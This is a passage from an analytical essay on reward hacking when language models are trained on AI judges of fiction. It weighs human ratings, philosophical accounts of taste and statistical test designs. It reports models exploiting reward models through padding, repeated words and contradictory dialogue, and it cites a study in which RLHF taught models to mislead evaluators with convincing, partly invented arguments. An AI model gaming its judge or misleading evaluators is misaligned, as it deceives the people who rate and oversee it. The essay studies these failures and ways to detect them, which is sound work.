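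In a second run, GLM 5.2 also looked for faults. It regularly read samples of the stories that the reward model favored and described any bad habits it saw, listing 15 by the end. The earliest, at step 10, was dialogue that sounds deep but makes no sense. In one scene a character says he wants to die and learns that he is already dead, and the solemn lines that follow contradict one another. Malformed words and stray foreign characters followed at step 15, and padding at step 25. Stories ran well past 2,000 words, with new villains who repeated the same confrontation and closing paragraphs that explained the theme again after the plot had ended. The list also included stakes that grew to cosmic size, opponents who gave up their beliefs after one short speech, and guilty heroes who discovered that the harm they had done had secretly saved lives.

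Readers can't follow the contradictory dialogue, which is a good reason to call the preference for it an error, either by the judge or by hurried raters whose choices it learned. The guilty hero who turns out to have saved lives is less clearly a fault, since many popular films end that way and lay readers may enjoy it. The researchers had told GLM 5.2 to look for tricks that degrade a story and had named length inflation as a typical one, so its list mixes real defects with one model's idea of bad fiction.

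A judge that scores one story at a time can miss repetition that a person reading several stories would soon notice. When the researchers trained on the reward model alone, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The word is not a flaw in any single story, so it gives the judge no reason to lower the score. The training method doesn't correct the habit either, because it compares the 16 stories for each prompt with one another. Once all 16 contain the word, none of them gains or loses by it, so no update discourages it.

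The counseling experiment had a similar outcome. Its judge, trained on the choices of clinical psychologists, was 78.5% accurate on test pairs, much better than any judge on the screenwriters' stories. Yet by the end of the writing model's training, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay", up from almost none. So a judge can agree with experts on most pairs and still train a model into a habit that would irritate them, because its accuracy was measured on replies from other people or models, before the writing model had begun to exploit the judge.

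The 15 faults GLM 5.2 listed don't include excessive figures of speech or rare words. The closest is a kind of allegory in which a whole society stands for one lesson about feelings. Training on the reward model may not have made the prose much more ornate, in which case the first premise of the defense is false for the trained model. Or the prose may have become more ornate without GLM 5.2 listing that as a fault, which could happen if GLM 5.2 shares the judge's preferences. We would need a count of the figures of speech, or a human reader, to tell which happened.

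### Human ratings before and after training

Two of the projects described earlier asked people to compare stories a model wrote before and after training on a judge. Motwani and colleagues' annotators and Li and colleagues' readers both chose the story written after training more than 70% of the time.

These results are the strongest evidence in favor of AI judges, because they rely on human judgments and measure the effect of training itself. The judge's score and human approval rose together over those runs, so the training as a whole wasn't reward hacking, at least if the annotators and readers were the people the developers meant to please.

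Part of the gain in score could still reflect no improvement for readers. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the 70.5% win rate in Motwani and colleagues' test corresponds to a gain of about 0.9 points on the readers' scale. Suppose the judge, given the same pairs, chose the trained model's story 95% of the time (an invented figure). That would be a gain of 2.9 points, more than three times the gain for readers. Reporting both the judge's and people's choices on the same pairs would therefore be more informative than reporting either alone. Reporting them at several stages of training would be more useful still, since comparing only the first and last versions can't show whether readers preferred one in between.

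Both projects also started with a model that had a lot of room to improve. Motwani and colleagues' model was small, and even after training it usually lost to a model twice its size. A weak model can please readers more by keeping track of its characters and finishing its plots, and a judge that rewards those things will look like a good one. Once a model can do both, the remaining ways to raise its score may be ones that readers don't care for.

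## Whose preference should count as the goal

If a developer makes readers' choices between two stories the target, a model that wins more of those choices has succeeded. But developers presumably want readers' approval because they want people to get something worthwhile from the stories. A choice made minutes after reading is only evidence of that, and it can mislead if the reader missed something she would have cared about, or if she would choose differently later.

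### What one quick reading misses

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that the public votes developers use to train and rank models often come from untrained, anonymous people who may spend about a minute on each vote. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains models on rewards based on people's judgments.) Two 1,000-word stories take eight minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so someone who spends one minute on them reads only an eighth of the text. The tone of the opening will strongly affect that person's vote, while a contradiction near the end will have no effect. The solemn but contradictory dialogue that GLM 5.2 flagged could easily win such a comparison.

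Wen and colleagues tested whether training models on approval leads people to make more mistakes, using two tasks with answers that can be checked. In one, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run tests. In both tasks, people earned more money for correct decisions.

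| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Judgments people made without a time limit | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions | Public votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | The two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

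The models' answers and programs were hardly more often correct after training. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions either way and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier. The difference was in the text they were judging. Before training, a wrong argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterward, wrong arguments were consistent and included convincing evidence, some of it invented. The programs had fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for first.

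Something similar could happen to fiction. Training on quick approval would first remove the faults that a hurried reader notices and leave the ones she misses. Giving raters more time may not fully solve this, since a reward model imperfectly copies even careful judges. The reward model in the table's first row was trained on judgments made without a time limit, and the evaluators' errors still rose.

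These were small models, and neither task involved taste. An answer is wrong even if nobody notices, but a reader who enjoys a story with a plot hole has still enjoyed it. Wen and colleagues' result therefore carries over only to faults that readers would mind if they saw them. In the question task, the "correct" answers were those that three to five people had settled on with no time limit, so the experiment partly measured how much hurried judgments differ from unhurried ones. That comparison also works well for fiction, because it doesn't require a correct opinion of a story.

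### Practice, comparison and prejudice

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume gave a reason to distrust a first reading. He thought "a flutter or hurry of thought" accompanies it, so the reader doesn't yet see how the parts relate or what is distinctive about the style. He added that one kind of beauty, "florid and superficial", pleases at first but soon loses its appeal, and people then reject it or rate it much lower.

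That sounds like a verdict on ornate AI prose, but it belongs to a longer argument:

1. Human nature is similar enough everywhere that certain qualities in a work tend to please people and others tend to displease them.
2. Various defects keep most people from feeling this pleasure or displeasure reliably.
3. A few critics are free of those defects.
4. The joint verdict of such critics is therefore the standard of taste.

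The defects are a lack of good sense, delicacy, practice, comparison and freedom from prejudice. Hume uses "practice" to mean long acquaintance with a kind of art, and he also asks for more than one reading of the particular work. Comparison matters because almost any work has some merit. Even the coarsest painting has a certain brightness of color, which will delight someone who has seen nothing better. Similarly, a reader who has met few figures of speech may admire a sentence in which the cold "took lodgings in the kitchen", but won't after seeing many others like it.

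Delicacy is the ability to notice small things. Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather thong. Similarly, a delicate reader would notice that the ornate version of the kitchen sentence left out the woman who came downstairs.

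Trained readers can still be prejudiced. Hume says that a critic must take up the position of the audience for which a work was made. A graduate of a writing program who marks down a holiday greeting for its lack of subtlety fails to do this, as does someone who dislikes a text because she suspects that an AI wrote it. Blind comparisons avoid prejudice better than most reviewers can.

Hume's critics matter because they detect what would please people generally if nothing got in the way, so his standard is close to lay readers' considered preference. He also thinks some differences in taste are nobody's fault and pointless to argue about, such as whether someone prefers concise or rich writing, or simplicity or ornament. So he wouldn't condemn the lodger for being ornate. He would have to object that people stop liking such sentences as they get to know them, which experiments can test.

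### Whether bad art wears out

Psychologists have found that repeated exposure to something often makes people like it more. Hyperallergic's *Bad Art Definitely Bad, Science Confirms* cites a well-known example, a 2003 study by James Cutting. According to Gizmodo, students in that study came to prefer an acclaimed artist's more obscure works after seeing them more often. If exposure always had this effect, more time reading ornate prose would only make people like it more.

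Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) suspected that Cutting's result depended on his use of good paintings. For their paper, *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, they repeatedly showed people landscapes by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian painter, and Thomas Kinkade, an American whose paintings of glowing cottages sold well but whom one reviewer accused of a crime against aesthetics. They then asked people how much they liked the paintings. According to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it*, people liked Kinkade's paintings less after exposure and Millais's more.

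Hume predicted this pattern, though Meskin, in *Bad Art*, says only that exposure to bad art "may decrease liking for it". The experiment used one artist of each kind, so it has the same weakness as the comparisons with three pairs of stories. Kinkade differs from Millais in color, period and subject as well as in quality, and any of these differences could explain why people tired of him. The experiment also doesn't show how readers would react to sentences, because it used paintings.

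Meskin and colleagues' search for more bad paintings for a follow-up raises a deeper problem. They considered the work of Armen Eloyan, which a critic had described as deliberately juvenile, but the paintings grew on them, and they began to find some of them smart or funny. They dropped Eloyan, reasoning that if his paintings were really bad, they should have liked them less over time.

It was reasonable for the researchers not to use paintings as examples of bad art once they no longer thought the paintings were bad. But if researchers remove every bad painting that improves with exposure, the remaining ones will all get worse, and the claim that bad art wears out can't fail. They can avoid this by choosing the works beforehand by some other criterion and keeping them all. The plain and ornate passages proposed earlier would meet that condition, so asking readers to choose between them again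 after a week would be a fair test of Hume's prediction.

### Whether practiced readers agree

Critics can give a joint verdict only if they agree. For *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (2008), Kaufman, Baer and colleagues gave 205 college students ten minutes to write a very short science-fiction poem modeled on haiku. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems for creativity on a scale from 1 to 6. Each rater worked alone and was asked to read the poems twice.

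The correlation between the poets' average ratings and the students' was only 0.22, where 1 would mean a perfect match in relative ratings and 0 no relation. The students also gave higher ratings, 4.47 on average against the poets' 3.09, but I put little weight on that difference because the two groups may not have used the same scale. The students' published average for one poem is 6.88, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 6. A difference in scale alone wouldn't lower the correlation.

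Disagreement within each group doesn't explain the low correlation either. Kaufman and colleagues measured reliability, which estimates how closely a group's average ratings would match those of another group of the same kind and size. For ten poets it was 0.80, and for ten students 0.58. For the full panel of students, however, it was 0.94. One can estimate how well the two groups' tastes would match if each group's average contained no random error:

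0.216 ÷ √(0.832 × 0.935) ≈ 0.24

The numbers under the root are the reliabilities of the full panels. So a large enough crowd of lay readers has a stable taste, even though any two of its members hardly agree. A reward model trained on 200,000 choices could learn this taste quite well, and for these poems the taste would differ greatly from the poets'.

Short stories gave a different result. *Furious Activity vs. Understanding* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2013) compared ratings of 205 stories written by college students. The ratings of ten professional writers correlated at 0.72 with those of 106 students. For random groups of ten students, the correlation with the writers averaged 0.56 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.76. The ratings of 41 people with some relevant experience correlated at 0.89 with the writers'.

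The pattern suggests that fairly modest experience brings people's judgments close to those of professionals. It is less clear that literary experience is responsible. Among the subgroups, students of creativity research came closest to the professionals (0.91), followed by working English teachers (0.86). But future elementary school teachers (0.80) did slightly better than students majoring in English (0.77). Each subgroup had only nine to twelve people, so these differences may be noise.

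Professionals and students broadly agreed about these stories, while trained and lay readers reached opposite verdicts on prompted AI excerpts. One possible reason is that the stories varied more in quality. College students in a psychology experiment will have written some stories that barely hold together, and almost anyone can rank those low. The human and AI excerpts were all competent, so readers couldn't agree just by ranking bad writing low. Choosing between two outputs of a current model is more like comparing those excerpts. The student raters were also judging creativity, which isn't the same as what they enjoyed.

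### Knowing both pleasures

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), defended educated taste without Hume's assumption that people share the same underlying responses. He defines the more desirable of two pleasures as the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, leaving aside any feeling of moral obligation. If they wouldn't give it up for any quantity of the other, it is also higher in quality. Mill then claims as fact that people who know and can enjoy both kinds of pleasure equally well prefer a life that uses their higher faculties. Where such judges disagree, the majority decides. He thinks no other authority is available, since even with pains, only people who have felt both can judge which is worse.

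Applying Mill's test to prose requires readers who know both pleasures. Trained readers have presumably read plenty of easy, decorated fiction as well as difficult fiction, while many lay readers know mainly the easy kind, so Mill would let the trained readers decide. They chose the human excerpt over the prompted AI's about three times in four, which is a majority but not the "almost all" that Mill requires.

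Trained readers may no longer be able to enjoy what lay readers enjoy. Mill requires judges to be capable of both pleasures, but Hume observes that someone used to the best work feels pain at work that is much worse. A reader who winces at the pewter-colored lodger may have lost the pleasure that another reader takes in it. Mill says that people who give up higher pleasures for lower ones have usually lost the capacity for the higher, through lack of time or opportunity. If people can lose a capacity by neglect, they might also lose one by training, and then a trained reader, like a lay reader, would know only one of the two pleasures.

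Mill also says that people who know the better pleasure sometimes choose the worse because they give in to temptation. That is often true. But if every writing graduate who reads a sentimental thriller counts as weak-willed or damaged, no choice could ever be evidence against his factual claim. As with the paintings, we can avoid this problem by settling who qualifies as a judge before asking what they prefer.

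Even if Mill is right about which pleasure is better, it doesn't follow that a model should write for that pleasure, because the reader has to be able to have it. The hard version of the kitchen scene, in which a woman puts on a man's coat, rewards readers who work out whose coat it is and only confuses those who can't. Kaufman and colleagues cite research by Paul Silvia in which people with some training in the arts understood complex pictures better than novices did and found them more interesting. So Mill's argument gives a developer a reason to follow trained readers' preferences only when the audience shares their understanding or would acquire it.

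### Taste and class

In *Distinction*, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1984) doubted that educated taste detects better pleasures. Surveys had found that people's preferences in literature, painting and music closely follow their level of education and, to a lesser extent, their social origin. To explain this, he compares a work of art to a message in code. Someone who hasn't learned the code notices only surface qualities, such as bright colors or a cheerful tune, while someone who learned it in childhood forgets having learned it and experiences a taste for the work as natural. Calling one's own pleasures refined then implies that people without them are inferior, and it also marks one's own social position.

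Bourdieu also describes a popular taste with its own standards. He says working-class audiences want to become involved with the characters and believe in the story, and they resist formal experiments that distance them from it. Weisberg said something similar about the appeal of AI stories, which state their themes openly. On Bourdieu's account, this preference is a different and equally coherent way of reading, which a panel of writing graduates would mark down because they learned to read another way.

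His argument is a good reason to be careful about whom we call an expert. Shared schooling in a few writing programs may explain the trained readers' judgment of the AI excerpts. It may also explain why more experienced raters agree with professional writers, because raters who have learned what professionals admire will give similar ratings to those who have learned to see more in a story.

But showing how people acquired a taste doesn't show that it is mistaken. People also have to learn to read, and that doesn't make the meaning they find on a page imaginary. Bourdieu's own account implies that the code lets people perceive things in a work that others miss. His claim about class has limits, too. According to a critique published by the University of Alberta's *Bourdieu 1984*, art has served to justify social differences only in certain times and places, which Bourdieu doesn't specify.

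The argument also applies to lay taste, since that comes from upbringing too. In a footnote, Bourdieu describes the patrons of fifteenth-century Italian painters, who judged pictures partly by the cost of the gold and ultramarine. The painters responded by displaying technical skill, the most visible proof of the labor their patrons were paying for. A reader who admires a rare word or an elaborate image may likewise be responding to apparent effort, although an ornate sentence takes a model no more effort than a plain one.

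Evidence from more than one group of readers would help decide between Hume and Bourdieu. If readers from different countries and classes, trained in different traditions, still agree about which prose is good, a local code is a poor explanation for their agreement. We would learn little from another panel drawn from the same writing programs. Kaufman and colleagues' earlier paper mentions several studies in which expert judges of art agreed across cultures.

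The code also complicates Hume's account of how to pick his critics. He recognizes that it would be circular to define good judges as those who like good books. He answers that whether someone has good sense, practice and freedom from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. That answer works for practice, and it works for delicacy if judges are chosen with tests like the barrel of wine. A researcher could alter a sentence in a story, as Moëll did with famous passages, and choose as judges the people who notice. Hume's answer works less well for prejudice, because a critic who learned a code in childhood wouldn't recognize it as a prejudice.

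### What a reader can't be wrong about

Hume begins with an opposing view, which he never entirely rejects, that every feeling is right because it refers to nothing beyond itself. A lay reader who says she enjoyed the sentence about the lodger can't be wrong about that, whatever poets think of it. For some purposes, only her enjoyment matters. Kaufman and colleagues point out that a film studio trying to predict ticket sales should ask ordinary moviegoers instead of critics. The same is true when someone asks a model for a bedtime story, because the point is for her or her child to like it.

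A reader's authority doesn't extend to everything she says about a story, however. On rereading, she may find that the dialogue makes no sense or that she no longer enjoys the story. Considered preference is an attractive target because it corrects such mistakes without replacing her as the judge.

It is hard to decide how many of Hume's conditions a reader should meet before her preference counts as the goal. Some, such as rereading calmly and not knowing who the author is, leave her much as she was, but practice and comparison change her. If Kaufman and colleagues' more experienced raters are any guide, a lay reader with enough of both would rank stories much as professionals do, and the distinction between considered lay preference and trained judgment would largely disappear. The developer would then be pursuing a taste the reader doesn't have and may not want.

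A developer could avoid this by specifying the procedure in advance, such as having the reader reread the story after a week and read five others by the same model. A preference she still holds afterward is one she already had, or nearly so. Giving her what she would choose under these conditions seems much easier to justify than giving her what she would choose after two years of graduate school.

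### A hundred ornate stories

A reader who judges each story perfectly could still be a misleading guide if she judges them one pair at a time. Suppose she receives two stories every few weeks, one ornate and one plain, rereads both carefully, and prefers the ornate one in all hundred pairs. Then someone offers her the hundred ornate stories as a set, and she doesn't want to read them, because she enjoys images such as a coldness that takes lodgings or a door like a mouth only once in a while.

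There is nothing inconsistent about this. Her choices told us how each story compares with its rival when she comes to it fresh, and the offer asks something else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plain story is always worth 5 to her. An ornate one is worth 6 by itself but loses 0.1 for every ornate story she has recently read. If a hundred stories include m ornate ones, their total value to her is

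500 + m − 0.05 × m × (m − 1)

A hundred plain stories are worth 500 to the reader. The best set of a hundred contains ten or eleven ornate stories and is worth 505.5, while a hundred ornate stories are worth only 105. After 61 ornate stories, she would rather read nothing than another one.

A judge trained on her hundred choices would score every ornate story one point higher than its plain rival, and each of those scores would be accurate. The judge's total for the set would be 500 + m, which is highest when all hundred stories are ornate. Any judge that scores stories separately has this problem, because the total always rises with more of whichever kind scores higher. Training with such a judge could not get a model to write ornately one time in ten on prompts like these. The J in Skalse and colleagues' definition of hacking has the same limitation. It is an average of rewards for individual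 texts, so it can't represent a target like the reader's satisfaction with the whole set.

This fault resembles that of the model that put "galactic" into almost every story, but readers might not have wanted that word in any particular story, whereas this reader does want each ornate story she chooses. Whether the training counts as reward hacking depends on how the developer has defined her approval. If the target is her choice in each comparison, the model has met it every time. If the target is her satisfaction with everything the model writes for her, the judge's score has risen while her satisfaction has fallen, which can happen even if no expert disagrees with her.

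If she had judged the hundred pairs in one afternoon, reading both stories each time, boredom would have led her to start choosing the plain story by the twelfth pair. Spreading the comparisons over time hides that boredom. So does dividing them among many people who each judge a few pairs, which is a normal way to collect data for a reward model.

She can ask the model for something plainer, but that helps only if she realizes what is tiring her and the model can still write plainly after training. The example also assumes that ornate stories become tiresome sooner than plain ones. If she tired of both equally quickly, the ornate ones would keep their lead, and choices between pairs would be a good guide. Hume and the experiment with Kinkade's paintings both suggest that some pleasing things become tiresome sooner than others, but neither establishes whether ornate prose is one of them.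 Even if it is, someone who reads one AI story a year would never notice.

A test could ask readers to compare bundles of stories instead of single stories. Each reader would get ten stories by a version of the model from before it was trained on a judge and ten by a later version, on different prompts, and then say which version she would like ten more stories from. With stories of 1,000 words, each choice would take 80 minutes of reading instead of eight, so a thousand choices would take over 1,300 hours. That is far too slow to supply rewards during training, but a developer could occasionally test saved versions of the model this way. If the later version won most single comparisons and lost most bundles, the developer would know that readers like its stories individually but tire of them after reading several.

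## How the choice of reader changes the verdict

Four kinds of text in the studies so far earned high scores from a judge, or plausibly would: Heilig's near-nonsense sentences, excerpts that prompted models wrote in the styles of famous authors, excerpts by models fine-tuned on those authors' books, and long stories with solemn, contradictory dialogue that a Qwen model wrote after training on a reward model.

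Reward hacking is a change during training, and only the long stories came from training on a judge. To compare the four cases, we can treat each as the end point of a training run that raised the judge's score, and ask whether readers like it more than the starting point. Heilig's series starts with his plain sentences about the man in the rain. For the excerpts, the human writer's version stands in for the model's earlier prose. This is only an illustration, because those models were not trained on a judge's scores to go from the human version to the AI one. The long stories start from the saved version of the model that did best on the outside benchmark.

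| Change in the text | Lay readers' first preference | Lay readers' considered preference | Trained readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sentences to near-nonsense | Hack (assumed) | Hack (assumed) | Hack (assumed) |
| Human excerpt to prompted AI excerpt | Success (measured, 57%) | Open | Hack (measured, 27%) |
| Human excerpt to fine-tuned AI excerpt | Success (measured, 70%) | Open | Success (measured, 58%) |
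| Best saved version to overlong stories | Open | Hack (assumed) | Hack (assumed) |

"Assumed" means that nobody collected human ratings and the verdict is a guess about what readers would say. "Open" means that the evidence doesn't favor either verdict.

Measured choices give opposite verdicts only for the prompted excerpts. Even there, the 57% doesn't quite measure liking, since someone can find a page fluent and not want to read another. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* asked readers which excerpt was better written, and told them to consider coherence, fluency and how well the text achieved its goals.

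If hurried readers were as impressed by the near-nonsense as GPT was, it would count as a success on first preference. Milder cases are harder to predict. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), which trained a model to write very long texts, reports that its reward model slightly favored certain sophisticated-sounding terms. The trained model also came to rely on stock openings such as "Early morning..." because they reliably scored well. Lay readers might like an occasional grand word and not notice the openings unless they read several texts.

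Ordinary readers might prefer the overlong stories at first, because the judge had a good record with roughly that kind of reader. It was trained on data from *LitBench*, which has 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories labeled with people's preferences. Reward models trained on those pairs matched people's choices on separate test pairs 78% of the time, versus 73% for the best general model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An online study with newly generated stories also supported the reward models' rankings. But a model trained against one of these reward models for 200 steps may write stories unlike any in either test.

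### How much trained readers should count

A developer who doesn't want to choose between lay and trained readers could use a panel of both. Let w be the weight of the trained readers, from 0 (ignore them) to 1 (ignore everyone else):

panel's win rate = (1 − w) × lay win rate + w × trained win rate

For the prompted excerpts, the unrounded win rates are 57.4% and 27.3%, which gives

0.574 − 0.301 × w

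This stays above one half only if w is below 0.074 ÷ 0.301, or just under a quarter, so a panel with one trained reader for every three lay readers would split almost evenly.

The average hides large differences between the three prompted models, as the weights at which each one stops winning show.

| AI text | Lay win rate | Trained win rate | AI wins if w is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, average | 57.4% | 27.3% | 0.25 |
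| Prompted, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 19.3% | 0.28 |
| Prompted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7% | 43.3% | 0.59 |
| Prompted, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.3% | 19.3% | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 69.9% | 57.8% | AI wins at any weight |

GPT-4o's excerpts divided readers most. Lay readers liked them better than any other prompted model's, while trained readers rejected them four times out of five. Claude's excerpts would beat the human ones even on a panel split equally between the two groups. Trained readers chose Claude's excerpts over the human ones 43.3% of the time, but each model wrote only 50 excerpts and the margin of error runs from 33% to 54%, so these readers may not have preferred the human prose.

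Both groups of readers preferred the fine-tuned excerpts on average across authors, so those excerpts win however the groups are weighted. But the result varies by author. With both groups pooled, readers chose the AI's excerpt 93% of the time for Cheryl Strayed and 49% for Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee.

A developer who counts all votes equally is also choosing a weight, perhaps without realizing it. With three trained votes and 19 lay votes on each prompted excerpt, w is about 0.14. The AI then wins with 53%, which hides the trained readers' strong preference against it.

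The data can't determine w, because w expresses whom the prose is for. One could avoid choosing w by requiring a majority in each group, a rule that the fine-tuned excerpts pass on average and the prompted ones fail. But this rule gives each group a veto, so a few writing graduates could block a style of holiday greeting that nearly all recipients enjoy.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

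To evaluate a real training run, the developer needs the blind test between saved versions of the same model, with lay readers, trained readers and the AI judge all choosing between the same pairs. The simplest form compares one version from before the training with one from after it, and gives the later version one win rate from each group of readers and one from the judge.

If all three are above one half, the training improved the prose by either group's standard, and the only thing left to dispute may be how much of the judge's gain the readers noticed.

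If the judge and the lay readers choose the later version but the trained readers choose the earlier one, the judge has learned a preference that lay readers share. A developer who wants to please lay readers has succeeded. One who wants to please trained readers has a judge that is being exploited, and needs different people to supply its training data.

If only the judge prefers the later version, the training has exploited the judge, whichever group of readers is the target. The judge then needs correcting, perhaps more than once. In the counseling experiment in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, the researchers built about 15,000 new pairs that set good replies against replies with the faults they had found, and retrained the reward model on them. Its accuracy on test pairs hardly changed. When they trained a model with the new reward model,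 its benchmark score again rose and then fell, and its faults were mostly different from the earlier ones.

It is also possible that trained readers like the change and lay readers don't. That seems unlikely with a judge fitted to Reddit votes, but it could happen with one chosen for its agreement with professional screenwriters, like the judge Li and colleagues built.

The test should use the same judge that supplied the rewards, with the same information. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) shows why. In its experiment, a language model repeatedly revised essays using a model judge's feedback, while people also scored the essays. The judge's scores diverged from the human scores when it could see earlier rounds of the exchange. An identical judge that saw only the essays, and whose scores had no effect on later drafts, stayed close to the human scores. Testing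 only the second judge would have missed this gap, which was smaller with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5.

### How many comparisons the test needs

If p is the true win rate of the later version, the number of independent comparisons needed to tell it from an even split is about

(0.98 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p)))² ÷ (p − 0.5)²

The 0.98 limits false alarms to one in twenty when readers are indifferent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real preference. The test needs about 355 comparisons for the lay readers' 57.4% but only about 36 for the trained readers' 27.3%, because a strong dislike is easier to detect.

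Weaker preferences take more comparisons to detect. A preference of exactly 57% takes 400. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages and 54% preferred the AI's. Detecting a preference that small would take about 1,220 comparisons.

These numbers assume that every comparison comes from a new reader. If one reader made all 355, the test would measure her taste very precisely and say little about anyone else's. When each reader makes m comparisons, the required number grows by a factor of roughly

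1 + (m − 1) × r

where r is 0 if a reader's choices have nothing in common and 1 if each reader always picks the same kind of text.

The margins of error that Chakrabarty and colleagues published for the prompted excerpts allow a rough estimate of this factor. It is about 3 for trained readers, which fits 28 people making about 16 comparisons each with an r of 0.13. Some trained readers evidently disliked the AI's prose much more than others did. The factor is only about 1.3 for lay readers. The test would therefore need about 110 comparisons by trained readers and 460 by lay readers.

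The low kappa for lay readers left open whether most of them leaned slightly toward the AI's prose or 57% always chose it and the rest never did. Their factor of only 1.3 strongly suggests a slight lean that many readers share. At most 516 people made the 2,850 lay comparisons, an average of at least 5.5 each, so the factor would have been 5.5 or more if each reader had always chosen the same way.

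Reusing prompts also makes the estimate less precise. If 19 lay readers judge the same pair and their kappa is 0.08, the variance is about 1 + 18 × 0.08, or 2.4, times what it would be if each reader judged a different pair. New prompts cost the developer almost nothing, so it makes sense to give each pair to only one or two readers.

The test is affordable at the rates Chakrabarty and colleagues paid. The 110 comparisons by trained readers would cost about $825 at $7.50 each. If a lay reader needs six minutes to compare two excerpts and give a reason, 460 comparisons would cost about $690 at $15 an hour. Using 1,000-word stories instead of excerpts would more than double the cost of reading.

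A result near 50% needs more care, because a rise in the judge's score with no change for readers also counts as hacking. After 355 independent comparisons, an even split has a margin of error of about five points either way, so the developer can rule out a strong reader preference for the later version but not a slight one. The developer should report how large a preference the test could have missed.

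Some disputes could be settled with far fewer readers. In the second run of the Qwen experiment, a story lost half a point for each fault that GLM 5.2 had listed. Over the last 50 steps, the reward model gave the stories from this run an average score of 10.93, against 12.19 for the run without penalties. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap predicts that people would choose the unpenalized story about 78% of the time. On the benchmark, however, the penalized run scored higher, 60.5 to 54.8 at the final step. If the reward model is right, about two dozen independent comparisons should be enough to confirm it. A clear win for the penalized stories would settle the question with equally few.

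### A target that follows the request

The verdicts above assume one group of readers, or one fixed mixture, for everything a model writes. A developer could instead choose the readers to suit each request. Someone who asks for a birthday card wants the recipient to like it, while someone who asks for a story to send to a literary magazine wants to please its editors. On the mixed panel, w would be 0 for the card and close to 1 for the story. The lodger in the cold kitchen might then count as a success in one text and a hack in the other.

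This is a smaller step than it sounds, since developers typically write rubrics for each task or even each prompt. A rubric for a bedtime story can already require that a six-year-old be able to follow every sentence. With a reward model, the developer could collect choices from several kinds of readers, record which kind made each choice, and include the intended reader in the model's input.

The developer has to fix the intended reader before the judge sees the text. If the judge inferred the reader from the story, it might judge an ornate story by the standards of people who enjoy ornament. The model could then raise its score by changing the apparent reader instead of improving the story. Developers face a similar temptation to choose the reader after training, because a large enough collection of readers will usually include some group that liked the result. Choosing that group would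 make almost any hack count as a success.

One objection to a rule based on the named reader is that most requests don't name one. "Write a story about a man who returns to his childhood home," for example, specifies a character and a plot but no audience. A developer could count how many requests in its own logs are like this. If the great majority are, the rule would rarely apply, and the developer would still need a default.

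The simplest default is to write for the person asking. That works for someone who wants a story to read on the train, and it usually means writing for lay readers, since most people have no training in writing. It fails when the text, such as a greeting card, is for someone else. The model could ask who will read the text, but that would add an exchange, and people who want a quick story may not want to answer.

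The developer could also treat w as a fact to estimate. If the model must write in one style for everyone who sends a bare request, w becomes the share of those users who have trained tastes, assuming the rest have lay tastes. Given the win rates for the prompted excerpts, the AI's default style would please more than half of these users, on average, as long as fewer than about a quarter had trained tastes. A survey of users could measure that share, but it could not determine how much weight trained readers deserve. The calculation counts a mild preference and a strong dislike equally, which some developers will think unfair to the minority.

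Even when no reader is stated, the people who supplied the judge's data act as one in training. For example, during its training on stories, the Qwen model wrote out some reasoning before each story, and the reward model didn't score that reasoning. At the start, 1% of these passages named r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum from which the prompts came. By the end of training on the reward model alone, 59% did. An unstated audience had clearly become part of how the model approached the task, though naming the forum doesn't prove that the model was fitting its stories to that forum's readers.

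A default would matter less if a model could write prose that both groups prefer, as they did on average with the fine-tuned excerpts. But each of those requests named an author to imitate and described what should happen in the excerpt, which told the model a good deal about its intended reader. The before-and-after test could measure whether any single style would do as well on requests that give only a premise, if the developer included enough of them among its prompts.
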